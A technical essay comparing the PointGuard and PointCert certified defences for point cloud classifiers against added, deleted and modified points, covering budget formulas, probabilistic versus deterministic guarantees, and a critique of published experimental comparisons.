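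### An attacker who knows the hash

MD5 is public, so anyone can compute which subset a point will land in. An attacker who wants to put a point into subset 167 can try slightly different positions until one has the right hash, which takes about 400 tries on average and almost no computing time. The attacker in the counterexample can therefore choose 141 separate chair subsets and put a point into each.

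None of this affects the theorem, because the derivation already assumed that every changed point reaches a different subset, that all of those subsets had voted for the winner, and that they all switch to the same rival. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025), which uses the same kind of vote on graphs, states explicitly that no attack within the bound can succeed, whatever the attacker knows. That includes the weights of the base classifier as well as the hash.

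A secret hash would make attacks harder in practice. An attacker who added 140 points without knowing the hash would hit only about 118 different subsets, since some points would land in the same subset, and only about 95 of those subsets would have voted chair. But the certified budget would still be 140, because the attacker might choose the right points by luck.

Cryptographers no longer consider MD5 secure, but its known weakness does not undermine PointCert's certificate. *Seeing Is Not Always Believing* (2023) discusses this weakness, which is that attackers can produce two different inputs with the same hash value. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses MD5 to check that a file is genuine. In PointCert, two points with the same hash value go into the same subset, as do any two points whose hash values have the same remainder. Even a thousand points added to one subset can change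 only one vote, so an attacker wants to spread points over as many subsets as possible, and collisions do not help with that.

### The same vote on training data

PointCert's proof is close to one that Levine and Feizi published three years earlier for deep partition aggregation. Like bagging, that method trains a separate network on each subset of the training data and lets the networks vote. But each example hashes into only one subset, so an attacker who inserts or removes an example can change only one vote.

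Their budget is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, with the same tie correction, divided by two and rounded down. This is PointCert's formula with an impact factor of 1. They don't need a separate formula for modification because they count an attack's total removals and insertions, so a modified example counts as two. The tie rule can raise the budget by one compared with treating every tie as a loss. It comes from *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), their earlier voting defence against attackers who alter one small region of an image.

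With 1,200 subsets of MNIST, each network trained on only about 50 images and was right 77.0% of the time on average, but the vote was right 95.9% of the time. The median budget was 448 inserted or removed training images. With 3,000 subsets, the average network was right only 49.5% of the time, but the vote was right 93.4% of the time and the median budget rose to 509. Using more subsets gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but leaves less data to train each network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that are much harder to classify, having less data per network had the stronger effect. The median budget was 9 with 50 subsets and 5 with 250, and with 1,000 subsets the vote was wrong on more than half of the images.

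Determinism is easier to ensure when the method partitions point clouds instead of training sets. Levine and Feizi's proof requires that the same subset of examples always produce the same network. Training normally involves randomness, so they had to sort the examples within each subset and fix the random seeds. PointCert trains its base classifier once, before anyone attacks a cloud, so the network only has to give the same label whenever it receives the same points.

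Zhang and colleagues don't cite deep partition aggregation, but *GNNCert*, which shares an author with PointCert, credits Levine and Feizi's work for the general argument. One extension of the original method for training data, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), lets the hashed subsets overlap.

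## How many votes can an attacker's points reach under each method?

A single changed point reaches the same share of the votes under both methods if the subsets are the same size. In the chair example, a random subset holds 25 of the 10,000 points, so each point is in 0.25% of all possible subsets. With hashing, each point is in one of the 400 subsets, which is also 0.25%. In general, the share is k/n for random subsampling and 1/m for hashing, which are equal when k = n/m.

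Zhang and colleagues explain PointCert's better experimental results by correctly noting that a changed point affects several random subsets but at most two hashed ones. But PointGuard also has more votes. Among 10,000 random subsets of 25 points, a given point appears in about 25, which is the same share as one vote in 400. The difference in subset size mattered more in their experiments. They gave PointGuard subsets of k = 256 points so that the two methods would be about equally accurate without an attack. Each point then reached 2.56% of the random votes, about ten times its share of the hashed votes.

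### Several points at once

The share of random subsets that contain at least one of r given points is

1 − C(n−r,k)/C(n,k), or roughly 1 − (1 − k/n)^r

With hashing, r added or deleted points land in r different subsets out of m in the worst case, so they can reach r/m of the votes. If the attacker moves r points instead, they can reach 2r/m.

An attacker who deletes 100 points from the chair affects 22.2% of the random subsets and up to 25% of the hashed ones. Deleting 400 points affects 64% of the random subsets and can affect every hashed subset.

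The share is lower under random subsampling because some subsets contain two or more of the deleted points, and each of those subsets counts only once in the proof. The attacker can't avoid this overlap, since every group of 400 points touches the same share of the possible subsets. With hashing, the attacker can avoid it by deleting one point from each subset. If the 400 deleted points fell into the hashed subsets at random, they would reach only about 63% of them, nearly the same share as under random subsampling.

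*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) proves that no other choice of subsets does better on this count. The paper studies classifiers in which each voter uses only some of the input's features, when an attacker can corrupt a limited number of features. One of its methods splits the features into disjoint groups, and another uses every possible group of k features.

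In the proof, the attacker picks features one at a time. Suppose 9,000 features are still uncorrupted, and every untouched group contains at least 25 of them. Then the average feature is in at least 25/9,000 of the untouched groups, so some feature must be in at least that share, and the attacker corrupts it. By repeating this, the attacker always reaches at least as large a share of the groups as the same number of features would reach if every possible group of k features voted. For point clouds, the result covers the removal of original points, and it means that hashing can't have a smaller worst case than random subsampling unless its subsets are smaller.

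For small attacks, overlap between subsets makes little difference to the share of votes an attacker can reach. Levine and Feizi made a similar comparison for training labels, with 60,000 labels and 50 in each subset. An attacker who flips 200 labels reaches 15.4% of random subsets and at most 16.7% of disjoint ones. They concluded that removing the randomness does little harm. But a training image stays in its subset when its label changes, whereas a point that moves usually changes subsets, so the difference between the two methods is much larger for point clouds.

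### The six budgets

The conditions for random subsampling contain ratios of binomial coefficients, which make it hard to see how the budget depends on the vote margin. When r is a small share of n, the share of subsets that avoid r points is close to e^(−r/m), where m is again n/k. Likewise, adding r points multiplies the number of possible subsets by about e^(r/m). With these approximations, solving the conditions for r gives simple formulas, which are compared in the table with those for hashing.

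| Attack | Random subsampling, approximately | Budget for the chair | Hashed partitioning | Budget for the chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | −m · ln(1 − g/2) | 170 | m · g/4 | 70 |
| Addition | m · ln(1 + g) | 214 | m · g/2 | 140 |
| Deletion | −m · ln(1 − g) | 469 | m · g/2 | 140 |

The budgets are calculated from the exact conditions in the two published theorems, assuming that the vote shares are known exactly. The approximate formulas would give 172, 212 and 482 for random subsampling. These formulas are least accurate for deletion, where r is almost 5% of the cloud.

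All the formulas are proportional to m. Halving the size of the subsets would therefore roughly double every budget if the margin stayed the same, but the margin usually shrinks because smaller subsets are harder to classify.

### Where the gaps come from

Ignoring overlap at first makes it easier to see why the budgets differ so much. Chair starts 70 percentage points ahead, and each added or deleted point reaches 0.25% of the votes.

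With random subsampling, adding or deleting a point can reduce the lead by only 0.25 percentage points, because no existing subset changes its vote. Deleting a point removes the subsets that contained it, and adding one creates new subsets. At worst, all the removed subsets had voted for chair, or all the new ones vote for sofa. The budget would be 70/0.25, or 280 points, for either attack.

With hashing, an added or deleted point can switch an existing subset's vote from chair to sofa. Chair then loses a vote and sofa gains one, which reduces the lead by 0.5 percentage points, so the budget is only 140.

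A modification removes one point and adds another, so it can reach twice as many votes under either method. Without overlap, the budgets would be 140 for random subsampling and 70 for hashing. Before overlap is counted, hashing therefore has half the budget of random subsampling in all three cases. Overlap changes the random subsampling budgets from 280, 280 and 140 to 469, 214 and 170.

The gap is widest for deletion, where overlap also helps random subsampling most. Every random subset that survives a deletion has a known vote, whereas a hashed subset that loses a point might get any label. After 140 deletions, the worst case with hashing is that chair and sofa tie at 45% of the votes each. With random subsampling, chair still has 50.3% of the original number of votes, and sofa has 10%.

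In practice, deletion also harms hashed subsets more than random subsamples. If an attacker deletes half the cloud, the hashed subsets shrink to 12 or 13 points on average, while PointGuard still draws 25. Zhang and colleagues say this is why PointGuard was more accurate than PointCert under their deletion attack, even though it was less accurate under the other attacks.

When an attacker adds points, overlap puts random subsampling at a disadvantage, because the added points also form new subsets with one another. After 140 additions, the number of new subsets is 41.6% of the original total, whereas hashing loses only 35% of its votes. Chair is still much safer with random subsampling, because it keeps all of its original votes, which are 80% of the original total. Even if every new subset votes sofa, sofa reaches only 51.6% of that total. With hashing, if the lost votes all move from chair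 to sofa, the two classes tie.

A modified point can change 0.25% of the random votes but 0.5% of the hashed ones, because it usually moves to a different subset and so affects both the old subset and the new one. If it stayed in the same subset, the hashed budget would be 140 instead of 70. Random subsampling's budget is higher still, at 170, because the sets of random votes that different modified points affect overlap. In the worst case, 70 modifications produce a tie under hashing, while chair still leads by 63.9% to 26.1% under random subsampling.

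### When random subsampling certifies more

With subsets of equal size and equal vote margins, random subsampling has the larger bound for every type of attack. This is not a peculiarity of the chair. When the margin is small, all three random budgets are about twice the hashed ones. As the margin grows, the ratio rises to about 2.8 for modification and falls to about 1.4 for addition. For deletion it rises without limit in the approximate formula. (For very small margins, rounding down can make the budgets equal.)

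For modification and deletion, the result doesn't depend on the approximations. The share of random subsets that contain at least one of r points can't exceed r/m, because r/m is the sum of the points' separate shares. At the hashed modification budget, r/m is at most g/4, and random subsampling tolerates any share below g/2. At the hashed deletion budget, r/m is at most g/2, and random subsampling tolerates any share below g. A similar argument works for addition as long as each subset holds less than about a quarter of the cloud.

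The comparison depends heavily on equal subset sizes. If the margin stayed at 0.70, random subsets could grow to 61 points before PointGuard certified fewer modifications than PointCert does with subsets of 25. The limit is 38 points for addition and 85 for deletion. With k = 256, as in the published comparison, PointGuard's budgets would fall to 16 modifications, 20 additions and 46 deletions. Larger subsets would normally increase the margin, but even a unanimous vote at k = 256 would certify only 26 modifications.

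PointGuard's sample must also be large enough to measure the margin well. For the chair, sampling lowers the random budgets by less than 10%, which leaves them well above the hashed ones. But when the vote is nearly tied, sampling can reverse the ranking. If 41% of the subsets vote chair and 39% vote sofa, PointGuard will usually abstain. With the same shares, PointCert counts 164 votes to 156 and certifies four added or deleted points, or two modified ones.

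The attacker must also be unable to plan for the random subsets. Every point appears equally often among all possible subsets, but some points appear more often than others in a fixed sample of them. Mesterharm and colleagues warn that a strong attacker can learn which features to corrupt if the same random groups are used repeatedly, and they recommend their other methods for such attackers.

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* compares 50 fixed random subsets with 50 hashed ones on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training pictures of clothing. Each subset holds about 1,200 pictures. At an attack budget of five, the ordinary certificate guaranteed correct labels for 8,635 of the 10,000 test pictures with hashing, and for none with the fixed random subsets. The average picture is in one random subset, but by chance around 30 pictures should be in six or more.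 An attacker who picks five of those can reach more than half of the votes.

Finally, both proofs make the worst-case assumption that a single changed point can give a subset any label. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines this assumption for votes on partitioned training data, where one flipped label is assumed to change a network's prediction. Knowing the networks' inner workings allows a less pessimistic calculation that certifies more flips. Similar knowledge about a point cloud classifier could raise either method's budget, though not necessarily by the same amount.

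### Would the margins be equal?

The comparison so far assumes that both methods give 80% of votes to chair and 10% to sofa. This is reasonable because a hashed subset with 25 points is much like a random subset of 25. But hashed subsets vary in size, with a mean of 25 points and a standard deviation of about 5, and uneven sizes tend to reduce the number of correct votes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of votes for each wrong label is inversely proportional to the number of points in a subset. A classifier that mislabels 20% of subsets when they all have 25 points would mislabel about 20.8% of the hashed subsets. The margin would fall from 0.70 to about 0.69, and the hashed budgets to about 137 additions or deletions and 68 modifications.

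The loss depends on the data, but uneven subset sizes did only modest harm in Levine and Feizi's experiment on training images. In another experiment on training data, *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* found that hashed and random subsets gave roughly equal accuracy after voting. Neither experiment measured vote margins for point clouds, but they suggest that the difference is small.

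Hashing also has only 400 votes, so its margin for a particular cloud can differ by chance from the margin under random subsampling. If each subset voted independently with the shares in the example, the margin would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, which corresponds to roughly three modified points. Hashing would do slightly better or worse on a given cloud than the equal-margin calculation predicts.

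For the chair, PointGuard with a margin of 0.70 certifies larger budgets than PointCert could even with a unanimous vote, though for addition the difference is small, at 214 to 200. PointGuard needs a margin of about 0.45 for modification, 0.64 for addition and 0.40 for deletion to match a unanimous PointCert vote.

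## What does a probabilistic guarantee give up, and can the randomness be removed?

PointGuard's budgets for the chair are larger than PointCert's, but each one has a small chance of being wrong, while PointCert's have none. How much that matters depends on what the error probability α covers and on which classifier the proof describes.

### What α covers

PointGuard measures vote shares only in a sample of 10,000 subsets, so it computes the budget from bounds on the true shares. α is an upper limit on the chance that the defender's random draw of subsets puts any of those bounds on the wrong side of the true share. If the bounds hold, no attack within the budget can change the winner of the full vote, so an α of 0.0001 does not mean that one attack in 10,000 succeeds.

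The ceiling α on the probability of a wrong certificate applies to each cloud separately. Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on 2,468 ModelNet40 clouds, so at α = 0.0001 the expected number of wrong certificates is at most about 0.25. Over a million classifications, it is at most 100.

The real numbers are probably much lower. PointGuard overstates the chair's budget only if the sample exaggerates chair's lead over sofa by more than 3 percentage points, which is about five times the typical sampling error. By a rough calculation, the chance of that is well under one in a million. A wrong certificate is also usually only slightly wrong, for example 171 modified points when the correct limit is 170. It does harm only if an attack modifies more points than the correct limit but no more than the certified one.

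Cohen and colleagues prove a formula that turns the certified accuracy measured on a whole test set into a lower bound on the true value. PointGuard's measured certified accuracy with 30 modified points is 69.7%. According to the formula, the true value is at least 69.5%, with 99.9% confidence, so wrong certificates have almost no effect on the published curves.

### Lowering α

Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees are too weak for security-critical systems that classify point clouds frequently. They give the example of an error probability of 0.001, which they translate into one incorrect guarantee per 1,000 classifications on average, though this rate is strictly an upper bound. A system that classifies a million objects a day could then issue up to 1,000 incorrect guarantees a day on average.

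But the defender chooses α, and a smaller α lowers the bound on the winning label's vote share only slightly. If all N subsets vote for the same label, the lower bound on its share is (α/c)^(1/N), where c is the number of labels. This is about ln(c/α)/N below 1, so dividing α by a million widens the gap by only about 13.8/N. When the vote is split, the gap between the measured share and its bound grows even more slowly as α shrinks, roughly with the square root of ln(c/α).

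For the chair, lowering the permitted error rate α a million-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0000000001, loosens the bounds on the shares of chair and sofa to about 0.771 and 0.122. This reduces the modification budget from about 160 points to about 155, and drawing about 23,000 subsets instead of 10,000 would restore it. At this α, a million classifications would produce at most 0.0001 wrong certificates on average.

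Cohen and colleagues varied α for their image classifier and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. Liu and colleagues report the same for PointGuard, as long as α isn't too small. α matters more for deletion when the sampled votes are unanimous, where the same change in α would lower the budget from about 2,100 points to about 1,900.

The objection based on frequent use is weak against PointGuard, because lowering α does not require a million times as many votes.

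### The vote in the proof and the vote that runs

PointGuard's theorem applies to an ideal classifier that counts votes from every possible subset, but the program that runs counts votes from only 10,000 sampled subsets. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) make the same criticism of the Gaussian-noise method for images in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*. They argue that the certified classifier doesn't exist in practice, and that the one that does exist can give different answers to the same input from one call to the next.

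The sampled voter rarely outputs a wrong label, though. If the chair's budget is correct and an attacker stays within it, the ideal voter still outputs chair. The sampled voter draws fresh subsets from the attacked cloud and outputs any other label with probability at most α. Otherwise, it outputs chair or abstains.

Abstention is the main weakness. Cohen and colleagues warn that their own sampled classifier can abstain at a high rate when an attacker changes the input by slightly less than the certified radius. PointGuard has the same weakness. After 160 modifications, the worst case for the chair is 46.8% of the votes for chair and 43.2% for sofa. From a typical fresh sample, PointGuard would compute a lower bound of about 44.5% for chair and an upper bound of about 45.5% for sofa. These bounds overlap, so it would usually abstain, even though it had certified its prediction against 160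 modifications.

Because abstentions count as errors, PointGuard's certified accuracy is, strictly speaking, a lower bound only for the ideal voter. The program that actually runs could fall below that bound against a perfect attacker.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the winner keeps a minimum lead instead of just staying ahead. For the chair, a remaining lead of 7.5 percentage points would let PointGuard output the label about 99.9% of the time. Requiring that lead reduces the budget from about 160 modified points to about 139. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) accounts for the finite sample directly by deriving a lower bound on the probability that a prediction made from N samples of the attacked input falls in a chosen region.

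In practice an attacker may find the gap hard to exploit. Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed image classifiers on 200 ImageNet pictures, using three methods that use only the output label. The changes needed to fool the classifiers were at least 30 times larger than the certified radius. Smaller samples made the attacks harder, because they search for the exact boundary between two labels, and that boundary is blurred when there are few votes. An attacker who knows the network's weights might do better.

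PointCert has no such gap, because the 400 votes in its proof are the same 400 votes that the program counts.

### Why a fixed random seed doesn't help

One way to make PointGuard deterministic is to fix the seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, so the same list of points would always get the same 10,000 subsets and the same label.

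Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but a certificate has to cover clouds that differ from the original. A typical sampler uses the random numbers to pick positions in the list of points. Inserting one point shifts the positions of the points after it, which can change the contents of every subset, even if the program sorts the list first. Dealing points into subsets in turn has the same problem.

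Zhang and colleagues used their PointCert method to derive a tight deterministic certificate for this version of PointGuard, but the certified accuracy was low. They explain that in the worst case a single added point can influence every drawn subset. If one point can change every vote, even a unanimous vote has a budget of zero.

With fresh random draws, this worst case is possible but extremely unlikely. An added point belongs to about 0.25% of the possible subsets of the enlarged chair, so the chance that it appears in all 10,000 independent draws is roughly 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰⁰. That is far below any ordinary α, but a deterministic proof must still cover the case unless something rules it out.

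The probabilistic argument also requires that the attacker not know the draw. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states the usual assumption for sampled certificates. The attacker may know the network and the clean input, but the defender draws new randomness for every query, after the attacker has chosen the change to the input. A fixed public seed breaks this assumption. A fixed secret seed would preserve it for a while, but the guarantee would still be probabilistic.

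Fixed random subsets work when every item keeps its place. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* certifies votes on training sets in which the attacker modifies examples without moving them, so the defender can list exactly which subsets contain each example. If the chair's points also had permanent places, a simple certificate would still have to assume that the attacker picks the points that appear in the most subsets (40 or more each, against an average of 25). It would cover roughly 90 modified points, compared with 140 for hashed IDs.

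One could also let each point's coordinates alone decide which of the 10,000 subsets it joins. An added point would then join 25 subsets on average, but an attacker who tried a billion positions could expect to find one that puts the point in about 60, and a proof would have to cover the worst possible position. PointCert avoids this problem because its hash assigns each point to exactly one subset, so an added point affects only one of the 400 votes, wherever the attacker places it.

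### When certainty matters

The difference is negligible when comparing methods on a test set. It is also small for a system that classifies many ordinary clouds, if the defender sets α low enough for the number of clouds.

An attacker who can submit the same cloud repeatedly is a harder case, because PointGuard draws new subsets each time and so gives the attacker another chance. At α = 0.0001, the guarantee allows up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong label in 10,000 attempts. The defender should therefore choose α based on the number of attempts an attacker could make, which may be much larger than the number of objects the system normally classifies. Repeated attempts don't help against PointCert because it gives the same answer every time.

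Whether abstention matters depends on what the system does next. If a car slows down and scans again, an attacker who forces an abstention causes a delay. If the car has to act on a label immediately, an abstention may be as bad as an error, and the relevant budget is about 139 points.

Sampling also requires trust in the random number generator. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson altered one bit in every 64 that a widely used generator produced. This misstated the robustness of image classifiers by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency. Their attack targets Gaussian noise and wouldn't work unchanged against PointGuard, but PointGuard's bounds assume uniform, independent draws. If a generator avoided certain points, the vote shares could be wrong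 by any amount, and lowering α wouldn't help. PointCert needs no random numbers once its network is trained, but an attacker who can replace the generator can probably replace the hash function or the network as well.

Deterministic certificates for images usually restrict the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks of up to two billion parameters whose output provably can't change faster than their input, so certifying a distance requires no sampling. PointCert instead gets its certainty from how it splits the cloud, so it works with any base classifier that always gives the same label to the same points.

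Zargarbashi and colleagues instead weaken the guarantee to save computation. Their α of 5% limits the share of all inputs that the system wrongly approves, so the error rate for a particular kind of input may be higher. In return, certifying an image takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, not counting the runs that choose its label. PointGuard's guarantee is far stricter, since it allows at most a 0.01% chance of error for every cloud.

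## How many changed points have been certified in experiments?

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used PointGuard to certify 69.7% of a test set against 30 modified points. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used PointCert to certify 79% of a similar test set against 50 changed points, and reported 0% for PointGuard. The 0% comes from the subset size that Zhang and colleagues gave PointGuard. No classifier could have scored above 0% with that setting, so the result does not refute the older method.

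### PointGuard in 2021

Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on random subsets of the points in each of 9,843 ModelNet40 clouds and tested PointGuard on the other 2,468 clouds, all with 2,048 points each. They set k = 16, N = 10,000 and α = 0.0001.

With 30 modified points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7%. An ordinary PointNet's accuracy was 0% under the attack of Xiang and colleagues. Gaussian smoothing's certified accuracy was also 0%, because at these settings its certificate never covers even one arbitrarily moved point.

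Their other test set came from ScanNet, which contains depth-camera videos of 1,513 indoor scenes. They extracted 6,263 training clouds and 2,061 test clouds in 16 categories, again with 2,048 points each, and used DGCNN as the base classifier. Each point has six numbers instead of three (presumably position and colour), so two points can be up to √15 apart. Smoothing's best possible radius is 1.56, so it covers 0.16 of a point, which again rounds down to zero.

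Liu and colleagues published the ScanNet results as curves without quoting values, and they describe the same pattern as on ModelNet40. Without an attack, PointGuard is slightly less accurate than the undefended network. Under modification, addition and mixed attacks, the undefended network's accuracy soon falls to zero while PointGuard's certified accuracy stays high.

For deletion, PointGuard was compared with DUP-Net, a 2019 defence without proofs that discards outlying points and then fills in the cloud with extra ones. DUP-Net's published accuracy on ModelNet40 under one deletion attack was 76.1% after 50 deletions, 67.7% after 100 and 57.7% after 150. PointGuard's certified accuracy for the same numbers of deletions was 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5%.

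PointGuard is 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points behind DUP-Net, but its figures are lower bounds on accuracy, while DUP-Net's are upper bounds. Liu and colleagues cite a later attack that often succeeds against DUP-Net, though they don't give its success rate. A guarantee this close to a measured accuracy is a good result for PointGuard.

### What those results imply about the votes

PointGuard computes all of a cloud's budgets from the same vote margin, so each published percentage is also the share of clouds whose margin exceeded some threshold. For example, certifying 30 modified points at n = 2,048 and k = 16 requires a margin of 0.42. The 69.7% is therefore the share of test clouds for which the correct label led by more than 42 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error.

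A threshold for deletions can be converted into one for modifications in the same way. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the theorem, not measured.

| Published result | Certified accuracy | Margin required | Modified points that margin certifies, n = 2,048 | The same, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deletions | 73.4% | 0.33 | 22 | about 110 |
| 30 modifications | 69.7% | 0.42 | 30 | about 145 |
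| 100 deletions | 64.3% | 0.55 | 40 | about 200 |
| 150 deletions | 53.5% | 0.71 | 54 | about 265 |

So PointGuard had already reached a certified accuracy of at least 53.5% at 54 modified points in 2021, on clouds with a fifth as many points as those Zhang and colleagues used.

The last column assumes that the margins stay the same when the cloud has 10,000 points. That seems reasonable, since 16 random points from a chair's surface look much the same whether they come from a sample of 2,048 or 10,000. But each point is in far fewer of the subsets, so the budgets are about five times as large. If the assumption holds, PointGuard with k = 16 should certify roughly 70% of 10,000-point clouds against 145 modified points. PointCert with m = 400 can't certify any cloud against more than 100.

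### The comparison in 2023

Zhang and colleagues kept about 10,000 points in each ModelNet40 cloud, reasoning that a real attacker would face the full cloud. They trained the base classifier, PointNet, on half of the training clouds and reserved the other half for a different experiment. PointCert used its default of 400 hashed subsets, with about 25 points each.

PointCert's certified accuracy was 79% against a mixed attack on 50 points. Certifying 50 points requires the winning label to lead by about 200 votes out of 400, so 79% of the test clouds were labeled correctly with a lead that large. The same lead certifies 100 added or deleted points, so the certified accuracy there must also be about 79%.

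This is a strong result for PointCert regardless of its competitors' results. In the 2021 experiment, the correct label led by 50 percentage points for only between 64.3% and 69.7% of clouds. PointCert's base classifier received more points in each subset (25 on average instead of 16), but it was trained on half as many clouds.

Zhang and colleagues report 0% at 50 points for both PointGuard and Gaussian smoothing. They ran PointGuard with k = 256 and smoothing with σ = 0.25, half the noise of the 2021 experiment, so the smoothing certificate again could not cover even one arbitrarily moved point.

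### Why PointGuard scored zero

With random subsets of 256 points, about ten times PointCert's average, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 26 modified points in a 10,000-point cloud, because just over half of the subsets contain at least one of any 27 points. The limit is also 26 for added points and for mixed attacks. PointGuard's certified accuracy at 50 changed points was therefore zero regardless of how the network was trained.

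Zhang and colleagues also ran PointGuard with smaller subsets of k = 32, 64, 128 and 256 points and reported the results in an appendix. The table shows the largest number of changed points that the theorem can certify at each k. Certifying that many requires all 10,000 sampled votes to agree.

| Method | Most added points | Most modified points |
|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, k = 32 | 218 | 213 |
| PointGuard, k = 64 | 108 | 106 |
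| PointGuard, k = 128 | 53 | 53 |
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 26 | 26 |
| PointCert, m = 400 | 200 | 100 |

Any of the three smaller settings could have scored above zero at 50 modified points. With k = 32, a margin of 0.30 is enough to certify that many, whereas PointCert needs 0.50.

PointGuard's limit of 26 does not apply to deleted points. With k = 256 and a unanimous sample, it can certify up to 227 deletions, slightly more than PointCert's maximum of 200. But large subsets still make ordinary clouds much harder to certify. Certifying 50 deletions requires a margin of 0.73 with k = 256, compared with about 0.12 with k = 25 and 0.25 for PointCert.

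### Was k = 256 a fair choice?

Zhang and colleagues kept PointCert at its default setting and chose k = 256 for PointGuard so that the two methods had similar certified accuracy with no attack. Both methods can trade accuracy for robustness by using smaller subsets, so a comparison at arbitrary settings could favour whichever method had given up more accuracy. Liu and colleagues had chosen the noise level for Gaussian smoothing the same way in 2021.

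Matching the methods at r = 0 is reasonable if clean accuracy matters most, but it is a poor way to measure how many changed points PointGuard can withstand. A user who expects attacks on 50 points would not choose k = 256, because the theorem rules out certifying against that many changes at that k. That user would look for the best certified accuracy at r = 50 over all values of k, and should choose m for PointCert in the same way.

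The appendix partly addresses this, but only for addition attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, PointGuard with very small k tolerates more changed points than PointCert, but its clean accuracy is much lower. This trade-off is much less one-sided than the 79% to 0% comparison. They show it as curves and give no values.

### Does sampling explain the lower clean accuracy?

Zhang and colleagues say PointGuard has low clean accuracy at small k because it estimates its vote shares from a sample. Sampling does lower accuracy somewhat, because PointGuard abstains when the vote is nearly tied, while PointCert always outputs a label.

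But with 10,000 votes, α = 0.0001 and 40 labels, the bounds overlap only if the vote shares of the top two labels differ by less than about four to five percentage points. PointGuard can therefore lose many clouds to overlapping bounds only if many clouds have nearly tied votes.

The 2021 results suggest that few correct predictions are near a tie. Between margins of 0.33 and 0.42, the share of correctly labelled clouds fell by 3.7 percentage points, or about 0.4 for each percentage point of margin. If correct predictions are about as sparse near a tie, abstention would lower clean accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points. This is an extrapolation, and the density could be higher near zero, but it would have to be several times higher to cause a large loss.

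Some direct evidence also comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran PointGuard with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 votes and found that certified accuracy hardly changed once the number was large enough. If sampling at N = 10,000 were still substantially lowering certified accuracy, they should have seen a clear gain from 5,000 to 10,000. Zhang and colleagues could have tested their explanation by drawing 100,000 subsets, which would narrow the range of abstention to about 1.4 percentage points.

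So sampling probably explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest is puzzling. The smallest random subsets in the appendix all have 32 points, while the hashed subsets vary in size and have fewer points on average. A network should therefore label the random subsets at least as well as the hashed ones. Yet PointGuard needed subsets of 256 points to match PointCert's clean accuracy.

One possible explanation is how the networks were trained. In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided every training cloud into 400 subsets and trained PointCert's network on all of them. Half of ModelNet40's training set is about 4,900 clouds, so each pass used nearly two million labelled subsets. The PointGuard recipe from 2021 draws one subset from each cloud in a batch, so a pass over the same clouds uses about 4,900. If both networks trained for a similar number of passes, PointCert's was trained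 on far more sparse clouds.

This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by running PointGuard's vote with PointCert's trained network on random subsets of 25 points. If its clean accuracy then matched PointCert's, the difference would come from the training, not the certificate. Zhang and colleagues have published their code.

### Attacks on the two methods

Zhang and colleagues also attacked PointCert and PointGuard directly, with up to 600 added or modified points and up to 7,000 deletions. Adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 could substantially reduce the undefended network's accuracy, partly because the attacker could choose any coordinates. PointCert was more accurate than PointGuard under every attack except deletion.

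These results have the same problem as the certified ones, since PointGuard again used k = 256. The attack may also have been too weak against PointCert. It searched for the position where each new point would most increase the network's average error if the point joined every subset, but in PointCert a point joins only one. An attacker who used the public hash to aim each point at a different subset that votes for the correct label would probably do more damage.

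In another appendix test, they adapted Jia and colleagues' image certificate, which keeps a few random pixels and blanks out the rest, to point clouds. It certified about as much as PointGuard and less than PointCert. The adapted certificate and PointGuard have the same condition for modified points, so their similar results are unsurprising, and the test isn't independent evidence that random subsets do worse than hashed ones.

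### ScanObjectNN and smaller clouds

ModelNet40's objects are computer designs, with clean surfaces and no missing parts. Zhang and colleagues also tested PointCert on ScanObjectNN, which has scans of real objects in 15 categories, with 2,319 training clouds and 583 test clouds. One version of the dataset contains only the objects and averages about 9,600 points per cloud, while the other includes their backgrounds and averages about 9,800.

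These results, also from 2023, compare different ways of preparing PointCert's base classifier:

- a standard classifier, trained on whole clouds and applied directly to the subsets;
- a classifier trained on hashed subsets, as in the comparison with PointGuard;
- a standard classifier with a second network in front of it that tries to reconstruct the whole object from each subset.

On ModelNet40, training on subsets gave the highest certified accuracy, followed by reconstructing the object and then by using the standard classifier alone. For ScanObjectNN, Zhang and colleagues plot curves for all three approaches but don't give numerical values. They don't include PointGuard in those plots, so the two methods can't be compared on ScanObjectNN from these results.

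The PointCert paper adds that its method still outperforms earlier defences when all the clouds are reduced to the smaller sizes used in earlier work, but it gives no numbers for this and doesn't specify PointGuard's k. If this comparison also matched clean accuracy, the same objection applies.

### A similar comparison on images and tables

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) compared disjoint and random groups on other kinds of data. Its method splits the features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, into disjoint groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines their predictions by vote. The competing method selects pixels at random and uses the certificate of Jia and colleagues, so it is close to an image version of PointGuard.

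Both methods have a setting that trades accuracy for robustness. Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned each method separately for the largest median certificate, which is the number of changed features that at least half of the test examples can withstand and still be labeled correctly. On CIFAR10, this gave 115 disjoint groups of about 9 pixels for partitioning and random selections of 15 pixels for subsampling. On MNIST, the sizes were about 13 and 25 pixels.

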